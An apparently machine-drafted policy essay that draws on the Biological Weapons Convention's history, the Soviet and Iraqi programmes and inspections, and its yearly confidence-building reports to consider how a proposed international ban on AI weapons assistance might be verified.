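# Lessons from the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures for verifying a ban on AI weapons assistance

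## Two bans on misusing knowledge, and what verifying them means

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It covers germs and other biological agents, as well as toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports 190 member countries, or "states parties". The treaty has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have had an arrangement to send one another yearly reports on relevant laboratories and activities, but many do not send them.

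In September 2026 the head of an AI company asked the UN Security Council to back a related ban, on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries have no experience of enforcing such a rule on one another. The BWC is probably the closest precedent with a long history. It too is meant to stop people from misusing knowledge that doctors and vaccine makers need, and governments have had fifty years to learn how hard such a ban is to verify.

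### What the biological treaty forbids

Under Article I, a state party must never in any circumstances develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons.

Article III bans states parties from transferring biological weapons to others, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing others to make or acquire them. In the United Nations background document *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office in Geneva that serves the treaty, summarises this as a duty not to help "anyone else". The treaty's own wording is narrower, because although it bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", its ban on assistance names only states, groups of states and international organisations. This difference hardly matters when a government arms an ally, but it matters a good deal for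 AI, where a common worry is that a private person will use it to get help with a weapon.

Article IV requires each state party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. The BWC binds only governments, so it reaches universities, companies and individuals through the laws those governments pass.

None of these articles lists forbidden germs. Article I applies to agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, whether an agent is legal depends on its holder's purpose and the quantity held.

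A laboratory may lawfully grow the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a new vaccine, and Article X even gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and information for such purposes. If the same staff grew the same strain in the same vessel to fill a weapon, their government would be in breach of Article I, yet a visitor looking at the vessel would see no difference. Quantity offers a little evidence of purpose, because a stock far larger than a vaccine trial needs calls for an explanation. But bacteria multiply, so a government with bad intentions could keep a modest, defensible collection until it wanted more.

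*The INTENT Framework*, a policy paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding on how to apply the BWC's definition, argues that the criterion covers gene editing, automated laboratories and AI-designed pathogens because it tests purpose rather than technology. Governments therefore don't have to amend the treaty each time biology advances. The paper also identifies two weaknesses. Intent is very hard to prove, and governments can disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. For example, after Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands took the position that the BWC does not cover insects.

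The point of the anthrax example also applies to what the staff know. Knowledge, equipment or software is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and weapons purposes. Vaccine scientists need most of the knowledge that weapons scientists need to grow and handle a dangerous microbe.

### What a ban on AI weapons assistance would be

AI weapons assistance means help from an AI system that makes it materially easier to build or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or comparable weapon. Whether help is material depends on what a person could do with the model compared with what the same person could do without it, using libraries, search engines and colleagues. A model that only repeats a school textbook does not give material help. Under a ban, governments would promise not to use AI for such assistance and to stop AI systems under their control from giving it to others.

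For biology, part of this ban already exists in the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that used a model to design a pathogen for hostile use would breach Article I, and one that lent its models to another state's weapons programme would breach Article III. The gap is in how the convention handles a company whose model helps a stranger develop such a weapon. Of the three articles, only Article IV covers that case, and it leaves each government to decide which measures are "necessary".

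The leading AI models can contribute to biological research. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with features like those of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*. That work is peaceful, but general skill in biology can also be used for harm. Bijl and colleagues count accurate and easily available AI-written laboratory protocols among the developments that make biological agents a growing threat in the hands of non-state groups.

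The companies treat the danger as real. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in biology. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and others also urge the US Congress in an open letter to close a gap in biosecurity rules that could help trigger a pandemic, Robert Hart reports in The Verge.

None of this evidence, including the enzyme and the open letter, measures how much more likely a would-be attacker is to succeed with a model than without one, which is the quantity a ban would depend on. Finding an enzyme is a different task from making a weapon, a written protocol does not give its reader the practical skill to carry it out, and company heads have their own reasons to want to look responsible. It still seems safe to conclude that leading models give useful help with legitimate biology and that some of that help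 would carry over to weapons work.

### Who wants such a ban, and where it stands

As of early December 2026, no ban between states on AI weapons assistance appears to be in force or under public negotiation. The proposal is recent. On 23 September 2026, Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France convened, the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc reports that Amodei wanted countries to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

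The difference between those two versions of the request would matter in drafting a treaty. A ban on *using* AI for biological weapons would mostly restate what the BWC already forbids governments to do. A duty not to *let* AI build them would give governments a new obligation to police AI developers.

Others wanted binding rules before Amodei did. Ahead of a UN meeting in 2025, a group of experts that included senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to Value the Markets' *AI's double-edged sword*, they cited the treaty on biological weapons as one sign that such agreements are possible. The treaty is good evidence that governments will sign a ban, but poor evidence that they will let anyone check whether they comply.

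The main obstacle is currently the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same Security Council meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the opposite view and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards. Those standards could in principle include a rule on weapons assistance.

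Governments often discussed AI that autumn, but mostly focused on other issues. After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without human intervention, ended the same month with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Russian opposition weakened even that commitment, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*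 (2026).

Governments also disagree about civilian AI. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Since governments are this divided over who should host discussions, they seem unlikely to agree soon on a binding rule about what models may do. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found that many of the 2025 talks were still at an "exploratory stage", in which governments were settling terms and listing concerns.

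SIPRI notes that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an effort to use AI to monitor compliance with the BWC. This effort differs from a ban on AI weapons assistance because it would not limit what AI systems may help people do.

### Transparency, confidence-building, declaration and verification

People who discuss these bans often use four words as if they were interchangeable. A single vaccine factory is enough to separate them.

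Transparency means making information available in whatever form and amount the provider likes, as when the company that owns the factory describes it on a website. If the government lists the factory in a yearly report to other governments, following an agreed form, that is confidence-building. According to the United Nations document, the BWC's yearly exchange is meant to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The exchange is not part of the treaty text. Members agreed on it at a review conference, a meeting held about every five years to decide how to carry out the treaty. A report may reassure or worry its readers, but no official body then rules on whether the country is keeping its promises.

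A declaration goes further, because a treaty legally obliges the government to report the factory and gives other parties the right to check the report. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way and has an international organisation to run the system. The BWC has no such system or organisation, and its secretariat does not treat the yearly reports as declarations.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence, by agreed procedures, on whether a country keeps its obligations. Inspectors might visit the factory, compare its equipment and records with the vaccine it sells, and report whether they are consistent. A declaration gives inspectors something to test, but testing it and judging the results are separate work. The working group that BWC members set up in 2022 keeps this distinction, with "confidence-building and transparency" as one topic and "compliance and verification" as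 another.

The same distinctions apply to AI. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, which is transparency. It would become confidence-building if governments agreed to exchange such reports in a common form, and verification only if someone outside the company had the authority to test the models and reach a finding.

### Why purpose is harder to check than objects

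Some of arms control's clearest successes have involved things that inspectors can count, such as missile launchers, whose number means roughly the same thing whoever owns them. The BWC deals with far fewer such things. Article I covers weapons and equipment designed for hostile use, and finding a filled bomb would settle most disputes about compliance. Without such a find, inspectors would see microbes, fermenters and trained staff, which a country with no weapons programme also has. The United Nations document describes biological weapons as easier to develop, transfer and conceal than other weapons of mass destruction.

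Bijl and colleagues propose inferring intent from conduct, since it can't be inspected directly. They would score each facility on four indicators: technical risk, the quality of its leaders' oversight, negligence and transparency. Each score runs from tier 1 (compliant and low-risk) to tier 4 (strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence), and an average gives the facility's overall tier. The main political attraction is that a poor score could start an investigation without anyone having to accuse a government of making weapons.

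Most of these indicators detect carelessness, but a weapons programme can be careful. One with good safety committees, tidy records and a plausible cover story could score 1 on three indicators and 4 on transparency because it refuses all audits. Its average would be 1.75, close to the tier that the framework describes as likely peaceful. As the framework's own paper acknowledges, combining safety and security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations. An inspector would do better to take the refusal of audits seriously on its own than to rely on the average.

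A ban on AI weapons assistance would have the same problem, and some of its own. Inspectors could count things such as chips, data centres and frontier developers, the few organisations that train the most capable general models. But counting them shows only who could offer dangerous help, while the ban concerns whether anyone gets it. The help itself is information. The same question about how a virus infects cells may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or somebody planning an attack, and the same answer would be correct for all of them.

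Another difference is that under the BWC, whoever holds the agent is usually the one whose purpose matters. An AI developer holds the model, but the purpose is the user's, and the developer may know almost nothing about the user. An inspector would therefore learn little by asking what Anthropic or OpenAI intends, and the drafters of an AI ban could not simply copy the general purpose criterion. They might limit what models can do for anyone, which would somewhat hinder honest researchers, or require developers to take precautions over who gets which answers. In the second case, verification would mean checking the precautions, much as Bijl and colleagues would check a laboratory's safeguards.

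Whichever they chose, they would run into practical questions that governments have already faced under the BWC:

- What gets reported? The yearly biological reports cover such things as research laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. For AI the candidates include test results, safeguards and cases of attempted misuse.
- Who reports? BWC members report as governments, even where the work is in private hands. In AI, most of the relevant facts are inside a few companies.
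- Who reads the reports, and is it anybody's job to compare them and notice what is missing?
- Who may check a report against the facts, and can the country or company concerned refuse?
- What happens when one government suspects another of cheating, and who is able to block an inquiry?

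## Why the biological treaty had no inspections, and the programmes it missed

The governments that negotiated the BWC left out inspections deliberately. Britain, which proposed the treaty, told the others at the outset that strict verification was impossible and that they should ban the weapons anyway. Within a few years the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main backers, was secretly breaking it on a large scale. Western leaders did not confront Moscow until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

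### The decision to go without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Poland suggested including germ weapons, according to NTI, a US non-profit organisation. But countries could still make and store both kinds of weapon, and many, including Britain, reserved the right to use them against anyone who broke the Protocol.

In August 1968 Britain proposed that the disarmament committee in Geneva separate biological from chemical weapons and deal with biological weapons first, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Robinson (2008) writes in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together* that the reasons are still not entirely clear. The minister Fred Mulley told the House of Commons that Britain wanted to begin with biological weapons because talks would probably move faster that way (Hansard, 1969).

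In their paper, British officials described verification, in the usual sense of the word, as impossible for both biological and chemical weapons. Microbes had peaceful uses, and a country could grow them quickly and cheaply in an ordinary or even makeshift laboratory. But governments cared less about keeping biological weapons than chemical ones. Armies had used gas on a large scale and some expected to need it again, so they would not stop making it without good checks. Germ warfare had never become an established practice, and people found it even more repellent than gas. The British thought the choice for biological weapons was between a ban without strict verification and no new ban at all.

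Britain still suggested some checks, in which a United Nations body of experts might investigate complaints and governments would open relevant research to international investigation if required. The final treaty has no such body. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes a system of self-policing, in which a government that found evidence of cheating could consult the suspect or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union could veto such an investigation in the Council.

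The United States made the British proposal much easier to accept. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official papers, traces a policy review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested in 1969. On 25 November that year President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, destroy its stocks and limit research to defence. He also endorsed the aims of the British draft. Three months later the administration renounced toxin weapons too. Because the United States had decided to disarm before it had a treaty, it had less reason to make inspections a condition of disarming.

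American tests suggested that biological weapons could work. Robinson describes trials in the Pacific in 1964, using caged monkeys, which reportedly showed that a single aircraft could spread an infectious dose over nearly 5,000 square kilometres. A common explanation for Nixon's decision is that the weapons had little military value, because commanders could not be sure how one would behave until somebody used it in a real war. But American leaders may have doubted that they needed such a weapon more than they doubted its effects, and another government could decide differently.

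In 1969 the Soviet foreign minister and the US secretary of state discussed Soviet proposals to ban chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union later accepted a separate biological treaty, and in August 1971 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspections on their territory, so Moscow would probably not have signed a treaty that required them.

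The joint draft also left out a ban on *using* the weapons, which Britain had wanted. According to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, Henry Hainworth, the British ambassador to the talks, warned that some countries would keep a legal right to retaliate with biological weapons, and that others might then become suspicious of innocent activities.

France refused to sign the treaty. Its representative told a UN committee in November 1971 that the treaty was a step towards "disarmament without control" and prohibited weapons that nobody was likely to use. The French also objected that countries would have to rely on their own means of observation, which many did not have. France outlawed the weapons at home in 1972 but did not join the treaty until 1984. Its objection about unequal means was a good one, because the evidence against the Soviet Union later came mostly through British and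 American intelligence.

### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1973, a year after signing the BWC, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that researched, developed and produced biological weapons. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly describes Biopreparat as a peripheral part of a larger programme, and says it made the work look respectable and passed technology to the military. Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the later visits to Soviet and Russian sites, so his account is unusually well informed. But he worked for one of the accusing governments, and the reports of the visits were still secret in 2002.

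Biopreparat's institutes tried to make known agents more effective as weapons and to develop new ones. Robinson also mentions Project Bonfire, a reported attempt between 1974 and 1989 to make toxin weapons out of peptides, small molecules that regulate processes in the human body. The source for this report is a defector's memoir.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and caused an outbreak. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Foreign governments could not easily rule this out from a distance, because people do catch anthrax from the meat of infected livestock. To choose between the two accounts, investigators would have needed evidence from the city, such as where the victims had been and whether they had inhaled the bacteria or eaten them. The BWC gave other countries no right to collect that evidence there.

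The outbreak made Western governments more suspicious, but Kelly reports that they organised no joint response. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to offensive biological work at Sverdlovsk. Ward reports that Russian diplomats still repeated the old tainted-meat explanation in later talks on adding verification to the treaty.

By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence agencies had collected a good deal of evidence that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. This did not persuade their political leaders to act until late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then raised the matter directly with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader.

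A second defector, Kantajan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew more about the organisation as a whole. He had also helped receive the first foreign visitors and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived them.

### The visits to Russia

Those first visits took place in January 1991, after Gorbachev invited British and American experts to see Biopreparat facilities. The two sides spent a long time negotiating the conditions, including which four institutes the team would see. The Soviet authorities used that time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

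At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing aerosols, fine airborne particles that can carry disease. At Koltsova, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors also saw a chamber there that could test how an explosion would disperse viruses of the smallpox family. In Leningrad, their hosts described sealed milling machines as equipment for grinding salt.

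The Soviet side wanted visits in return. In December 1991 its experts toured four American sites. They found derelict remains of the programme Nixon had ended, and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed weapons capability.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia set more formal terms for the visits in a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia announced that it had stopped offensive research and dismantled production lines, and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected commercial secrets. The plan was to give 24 hours' notice. The three countries left military sites for later negotiation.

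The first test was an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. In November 1992, British and American experts attended as observers, but they ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The Russian commission then concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper.

The British and Americans visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Two of these, Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their grounds with other organisations of concern. Russia counted each organisation as a separate site, so the visitors would have had to give up one of their four visits to look next door. Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found evidence of activity since 1975 that was hard to reconcile with civilian work:

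- large-scale production in hardened buildings;
- aerosol test chambers;
- stronger containment than the current work required;
- space for lines to fill weapons.

Russian teams made return visits in early 1994 to three American sites and one British company. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted them to two of the American sites only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Evans Medical in Liverpool coped much better. With government advisers on hand, it gave the Russians the access they asked for and satisfied Kelly, at least, that it had never done prohibited work.

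The visits then stopped, although nobody formally ended the agreement. The main dispute was over military sites, which Russia would not open. The three governments also failed to agree on how future visits should work. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes in April 1994. Russia's account, given that October, fell well short of what they expected. Britain and the United States also had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state about the process, and Kelly reports that the letter went unanswered.

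Russia bears most of the blame for this, but the equal treatment of the three countries did not help. The British and Americans wanted to investigate a specific suspicion. Once they accepted return visits, Russia could answer questions about Obolensk with questions about Pfizer. Kelly thinks tougher negotiation might have prevented this, but concedes that the return visits helped to keep the process going.

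The visits were still useful. They supported Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams saw, and some equipment at Obolensk was gone by the end, though Kelly is unsure how much of the change was due to the agreement. The teams found no "smoking gun", and the military part of the programme stayed hidden.

### The inspections in Iraq

The UN inspectors who worked in Iraq from 1991 were in a much stronger position. The Security Council created their organisation, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, and Iraq had to accept it under the terms that ended the war. Iraq got no right to inspect British or American sites in return. Kelly, who led and joined many of the inspections, calls the regime "remarkably intrusive" and saw little prospect that Russia would ever accept anything like it. Several people who had taken part in the visits to Russia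 became key inspectors in Iraq, where their experience of evasive hosts proved valuable.

Even with these advantages, the commission did not get a quick or complete answer. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme, hid evidence and misled the inspectors. Kelly credits a defector's account with prompting a partial admission, much as Pasechnik's had in the Soviet case. When the commission's work ended in 1999, serious doubts remained about what Iraq had kept.

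Those doubts were not borne out. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of biological weapons. Iraq is evidence that inspectors with strong powers can help to expose a programme that a government denies, but may still be unable to show that it has ended, particularly if that government has lied to them for years.

### Would inspectors have caught the Soviet programme?

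The visits to Russia lend some support to the view that a BWC with inspectors would have exposed Biopreparat in the 1970s. The teams had at most 15 members, including interpreters, and their hosts had prepared for them. Even so, the teams repeatedly saw things that would be hard to explain if the sites were only vaccine plants or research institutes.

But these teams knew where to look. They chose the first four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well, and they used satellite pictures and defectors' accounts to judge what their hosts told them. Inspectors in 1976 would have had far less to go on. They would probably have started from the Soviet government's own list of sites, which would have described Biopreparat's institutes as civilian medical research, if it included them at all. A fermenter or a test chamber might have made the inspectors suspicious, but Britain and the United States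 had suspicions by the mid-1980s and did little about them.

Inspections might also have discouraged the Soviet programme by making it harder to hide. The leadership would have had to disguise more of the work or move it to military sites, which is slow and expensive. But the leadership had already created a civilian cover organisation even though the treaty had no inspectors, so the extra time and expense might not have stopped them.

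The best opportunity was probably the 1979 outbreak at Sverdlovsk. An outbreak leaves patients, graves and medical records over a wide area, and a government can't hide these as easily as it can clean up a laboratory. A prompt investigation would have had a specific question and a fair chance of answering it. Russia's later conduct suggests that it saw the danger. According to Ward, in the talks of the 1990s Russia opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks and proposed excluding evidence from defectors, the two sources that had done most to expose the Soviet programme.

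The Soviet Union probably would not have signed a treaty with inspections or let the inspectors work, though all of this assumes it would have done both. The realistic alternative in 1972 may have been the one in Britain's paper, which was no new ban, and the Soviet programme would hardly have been smaller without a ban.

Kelly argues that secret violations are easy because the BWC has no verification procedures, but also that no procedure devised by 2002 could have established whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. Only a full disclosure by Russia could do that. It seems likely that inspections alone would have missed the Soviet programme or left it unproved, and that inspections guided by good intelligence would have had a much better chance.

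### Why so few countries built the weapons

The Soviet case was the worst failure in the treaty's history, but not a typical one. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, though many people had feared they would, and gives the BWC a major part of the credit.

It is hard to establish how much the BWC itself kept governments from building biological weapons. If most governments thought the weapons unreliable and repellent, few would have built them even without a treaty. The American decision to renounce them in 1969, before the BWC existed, fits that explanation. On the other hand, weapons that great powers develop tend to spread, because copying a weapon is easier than inventing one. By persuading most countries to renounce biological weapons publicly, the BWC may have kept some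 of them from reconsidering.

The lack of inspectors did relatively little harm with governments that did not want biological weapons. The Soviet Union did want them, and the treaty did not stop its programme. But the treaty made the programme illegal, which gave Bush and Thatcher clear grounds to confront Gorbachev once they had evidence they trusted.

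## How the yearly reports work and who files them

By the mid-1980s Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC, but the treaty gave its members no regular way to learn what went on in one another's laboratories. At their second review conference, in September 1986, the members agreed to start exchanging information every year under what they called confidence-building measures (CBMs). A country's yearly report is called its CBM return.

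The exchange was meant to increase cooperation in peaceful biology as well as reduce suspicion. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts in 2023 and early 2024. Interviewees from poorer countries particularly valued the reports as a way to find research partners and offers of help.

### How the system grew

Scientific and technical experts met in 1987 and drew up the first forms. Governments were to report research centres and laboratories on one form, abnormal disease outbreaks on another, and their efforts to promote contact between scientists on a third. A fourth measure, on scientific publications, had no form.

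Members made the only large change to the reports at the third review conference in 1991, when they added a cover sheet and forms on biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. In 2006 they created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), gave it the job of collecting and distributing the reports, and asked for electronic forms and a secure website. In 2011 they dropped the form on contacts between scientists and made small changes to some of the others.

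The forms have stayed the same since then. In 2012 and 2013, members discussed how to get more countries to take part. They discussed the number and quality of returns again between 2018 and 2020, but changed nothing. Daniel Feakes, the head of the ISU, told them in August 2025 that the current system was "pretty much set out way back in 1991", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool about twenty years after 1991.

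The way governments send and store the returns has changed more. The ISU opened an online platform in 2018 and replaced it with a much better one in March 2024. Voluntary contributions paid for both. The platform now holds every return that governments have filed since 1987, more than 2,300 in total.

### What governments report

A return consists of a cover sheet and six forms, with a gap in the lettering where Form D used to be:

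- **Form 0** is the cover sheet. For each of the other forms, a government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare".
- **Form A** has two parts. Part 1 covers research centres and laboratories, and part 2 covers national programmes for defence against biological weapons.
- **Form B** covers outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins.
- **Form C** covers what the government does to encourage scientists to publish their results and others to use them. The answers include lists of scientific papers.
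- **Form E** covers laws, regulations and other measures.
- **Form F** covers past biological programmes, both offensive and defensive.
- **Form G** covers factories that make vaccines for people.

Apart from the old weapons programmes on Form F, nearly everything on this list is legal. Governments report it because outsiders could mistake it for weapons work or because it could conceal a weapons programme. The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak would have belonged on Form B, and Biopreparat's institutes on Form A.

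A yearly report contains only what a government chooses to include. Russia told the other members in 2025 that it had taken part every year since 1987, but the Soviet biological weapons programme was still running during the first few of those years.

Belarus gave a more recent example of what governments hope to get from the returns. At the August 2025 meeting it asked about BioCity, a large biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania with laboratories suitable for work on airborne microbes. Belarus wanted assurance that no dual-use work was possible there, and hoped Lithuania would provide it through its CBMs. Relations between the two countries are poor, so Belarus may also have wanted to cast suspicion on Lithuania. Belarus could learn from a return what Lithuania says the laboratories do, but could not use it to rule out dual-use work, since almost any laboratory of that kind does some.

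### How a country prepares its return

An imaginary country can illustrate the work behind a return. It has a public health institute with a high-containment laboratory, a small army programme to protect soldiers from biological attack, and a private company that makes measles vaccine. It has never made biological weapons. Its national contact point, an official in the foreign ministry, deals with the ISU and puts the return together.

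Early in 2026 the official starts collecting information about 2025, because each return covers the previous calendar year. The official knows very little of it first-hand. The health ministry has to describe the institute for part 1 of Form A and look for outbreaks that belong on Form B. The defence ministry describes the army programme for part 2. Several ministries have laws and regulations to list on Form E. The vaccine company has the details for Form G, and the official may have no legal power to make it hand them over. Form F covers past defensive work as well as past weapons programmes, so even though the country never had the weapons, somebody has to find out what the army programme did in earlier years.

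The return is due on 15 April. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* asks governments to meet this deadline whenever possible, but adds that a late return is much better than none. Governments can write the return in any of the six official UN languages and upload it to the platform, email it or send it by post. Most still send a PDF by email. Of the first 102 returns in 2025, only 30 came through the platform.

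The government also has to choose who may read the return. Only other BWC members can open a restricted return, using a password, while anyone can read a public one. As of August 2025, 65 per cent of that year's returns were restricted. Some governments may restrict their returns out of habit. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought that governments had chosen restriction years ago and never reconsidered it, or did not know that their returns were restricted. In 2023 Belgium and the United States each filed two versions, one public and one restricted.

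The official's job is much easier the next year. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they start from the previous year's return and update it where necessary. If no laws have changed, the official can tick "nothing new to declare" for Form E.

The rules are loose even on basic points. In August 2025, Germany asked when a country that has just joined the treaty should file its first report. Feakes had no precise answer and said it depended partly on how the country wanted to handle the matter.

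### Whether filing is compulsory

The 1986 conference agreed that members "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation". The measures were "politically binding", and governments have disagreed ever since about whether this means they have to file.

Those who think members are obliged to file the reports argue that a political commitment is still a commitment. Members adopted the measures by consensus at a review conference, and they decide their yearly financial contributions and meeting dates the same way. On this view, a government that accepts those decisions has no good reason to treat the decision on CBMs as optional.

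Others reply that the measures are not in the treaty, so no government has a legal duty to carry them out. Later review conferences give this view some support, since they have "urged" or "called upon" members to file, as the UN General Assembly does in its yearly resolution on the BWC. Those words sound more like a request than a reminder of a duty.

The 1986 wording seems to favour the first view, since "are to implement" is much stronger than encouragement. But a government's reading of the phrase doesn't determine whether it files. Algeria described CBMs as voluntary at the August 2025 meeting, and said in the same speech that it prioritises filing a full return on time every year. The BWC also has no penalty for governments that believe they must file but don't. Still, Shearer and colleagues found substantial support for both views, including among national delegations, and think the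 disagreement probably helps keep participation low.

One way to end the dispute would be to make the returns mandatory, which several speakers supported in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). However, some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees said any legal duty to report should be part of a wider agreement that includes verification, and members have been unable to reach one.

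The reporting system under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 gives some idea of what a legal duty to report would achieve. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every country to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to send the Council a first report on what it has done. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) reports that 185 of the UN's 193 members (96 per cent) have sent this compulsory first report, while 154 of the BWC's 189 members (81 per cent) have filed at least one CBM return.

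The advantage disappears after the first report. Only 124 countries, or 64 per cent, have sent the Security Council additional information. The comparison is rough, because Resolution 1540 calls for updates when appropriate or on request rather than every year. But it suggests that a legal duty would bring in most of the missing first reports and might do much less to keep governments filing every year.

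### How many governments file

Few governments took part in the early years, and until 2021 fewer than half of members filed in any one year. Governments have filed about 2,300 returns since 1987, or roughly 59 a year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes a minor peak in 2016, when a review conference drew attention to the subject, then a small dip in 2017 and a steady rise since.

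| Year | Returns | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 95, with the year not yet over | about 52% |
| 2023 | 104 or 106 | 56% or 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025 | 102 by mid-August | 54% |

The 2022 figure, a record at the time, comes from the BioWeapons Prevention Project, which publishes reports on BWC meetings (BWPP 2022). For 2023, Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns and CBW Events counted 106. The difference may come from late returns or from how each source treated countries that filed twice. Membership counts also differ slightly. CBW Events (2025) lists Comoros and Kiribati, which both joined in 2025, as the 188th and 189th members, while SIPRI gives a total of 190 after they joined. This difference has almost no effect on the shares.

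The 2025 figure is a mid-year count, so it does not show a fall. Feakes said it was 14 higher than at the same point in 2024. At least 25 of the returns for 2024 must therefore have arrived after mid-August, four months or more past the deadline. If as many arrived that late in 2025, the total would be about 127, or two-thirds of members. Governments have also become more punctual, with 67 meeting the April deadline in 2025, up from 39 in 2020.

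A yearly total does not show whether the same countries file each time. Smith and colleagues use an ISU count from July 2025 that does:

- 60 members had filed every year since 2020.
- 76 had filed in some of those years but not all.
- 18 had filed before 2020 but not since.
- 35 had never filed.

A month later, Feakes put the number of countries that had filed every year since 2020 at 63, presumably because a few more had submitted their 2025 reports.

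The 1986 decision asked all members to file every year, but only about a third do. The largest group of governments files in some years and skips others. These governments can't have a strong objection to the system, since they have used it recently, and they must have had somebody who knew how to fill in the forms, at least for a while.

### Who is missing, and why

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026) publicly lists the countries that filed in a given year, including those whose reports are restricted. It is much harder to find out why the others did not file. Feakes told members that governments which rarely or never file had given the Unit little information about their reasons. Most accounts of the barriers to filing therefore come from countries that do file or that have sent someone to a workshop.

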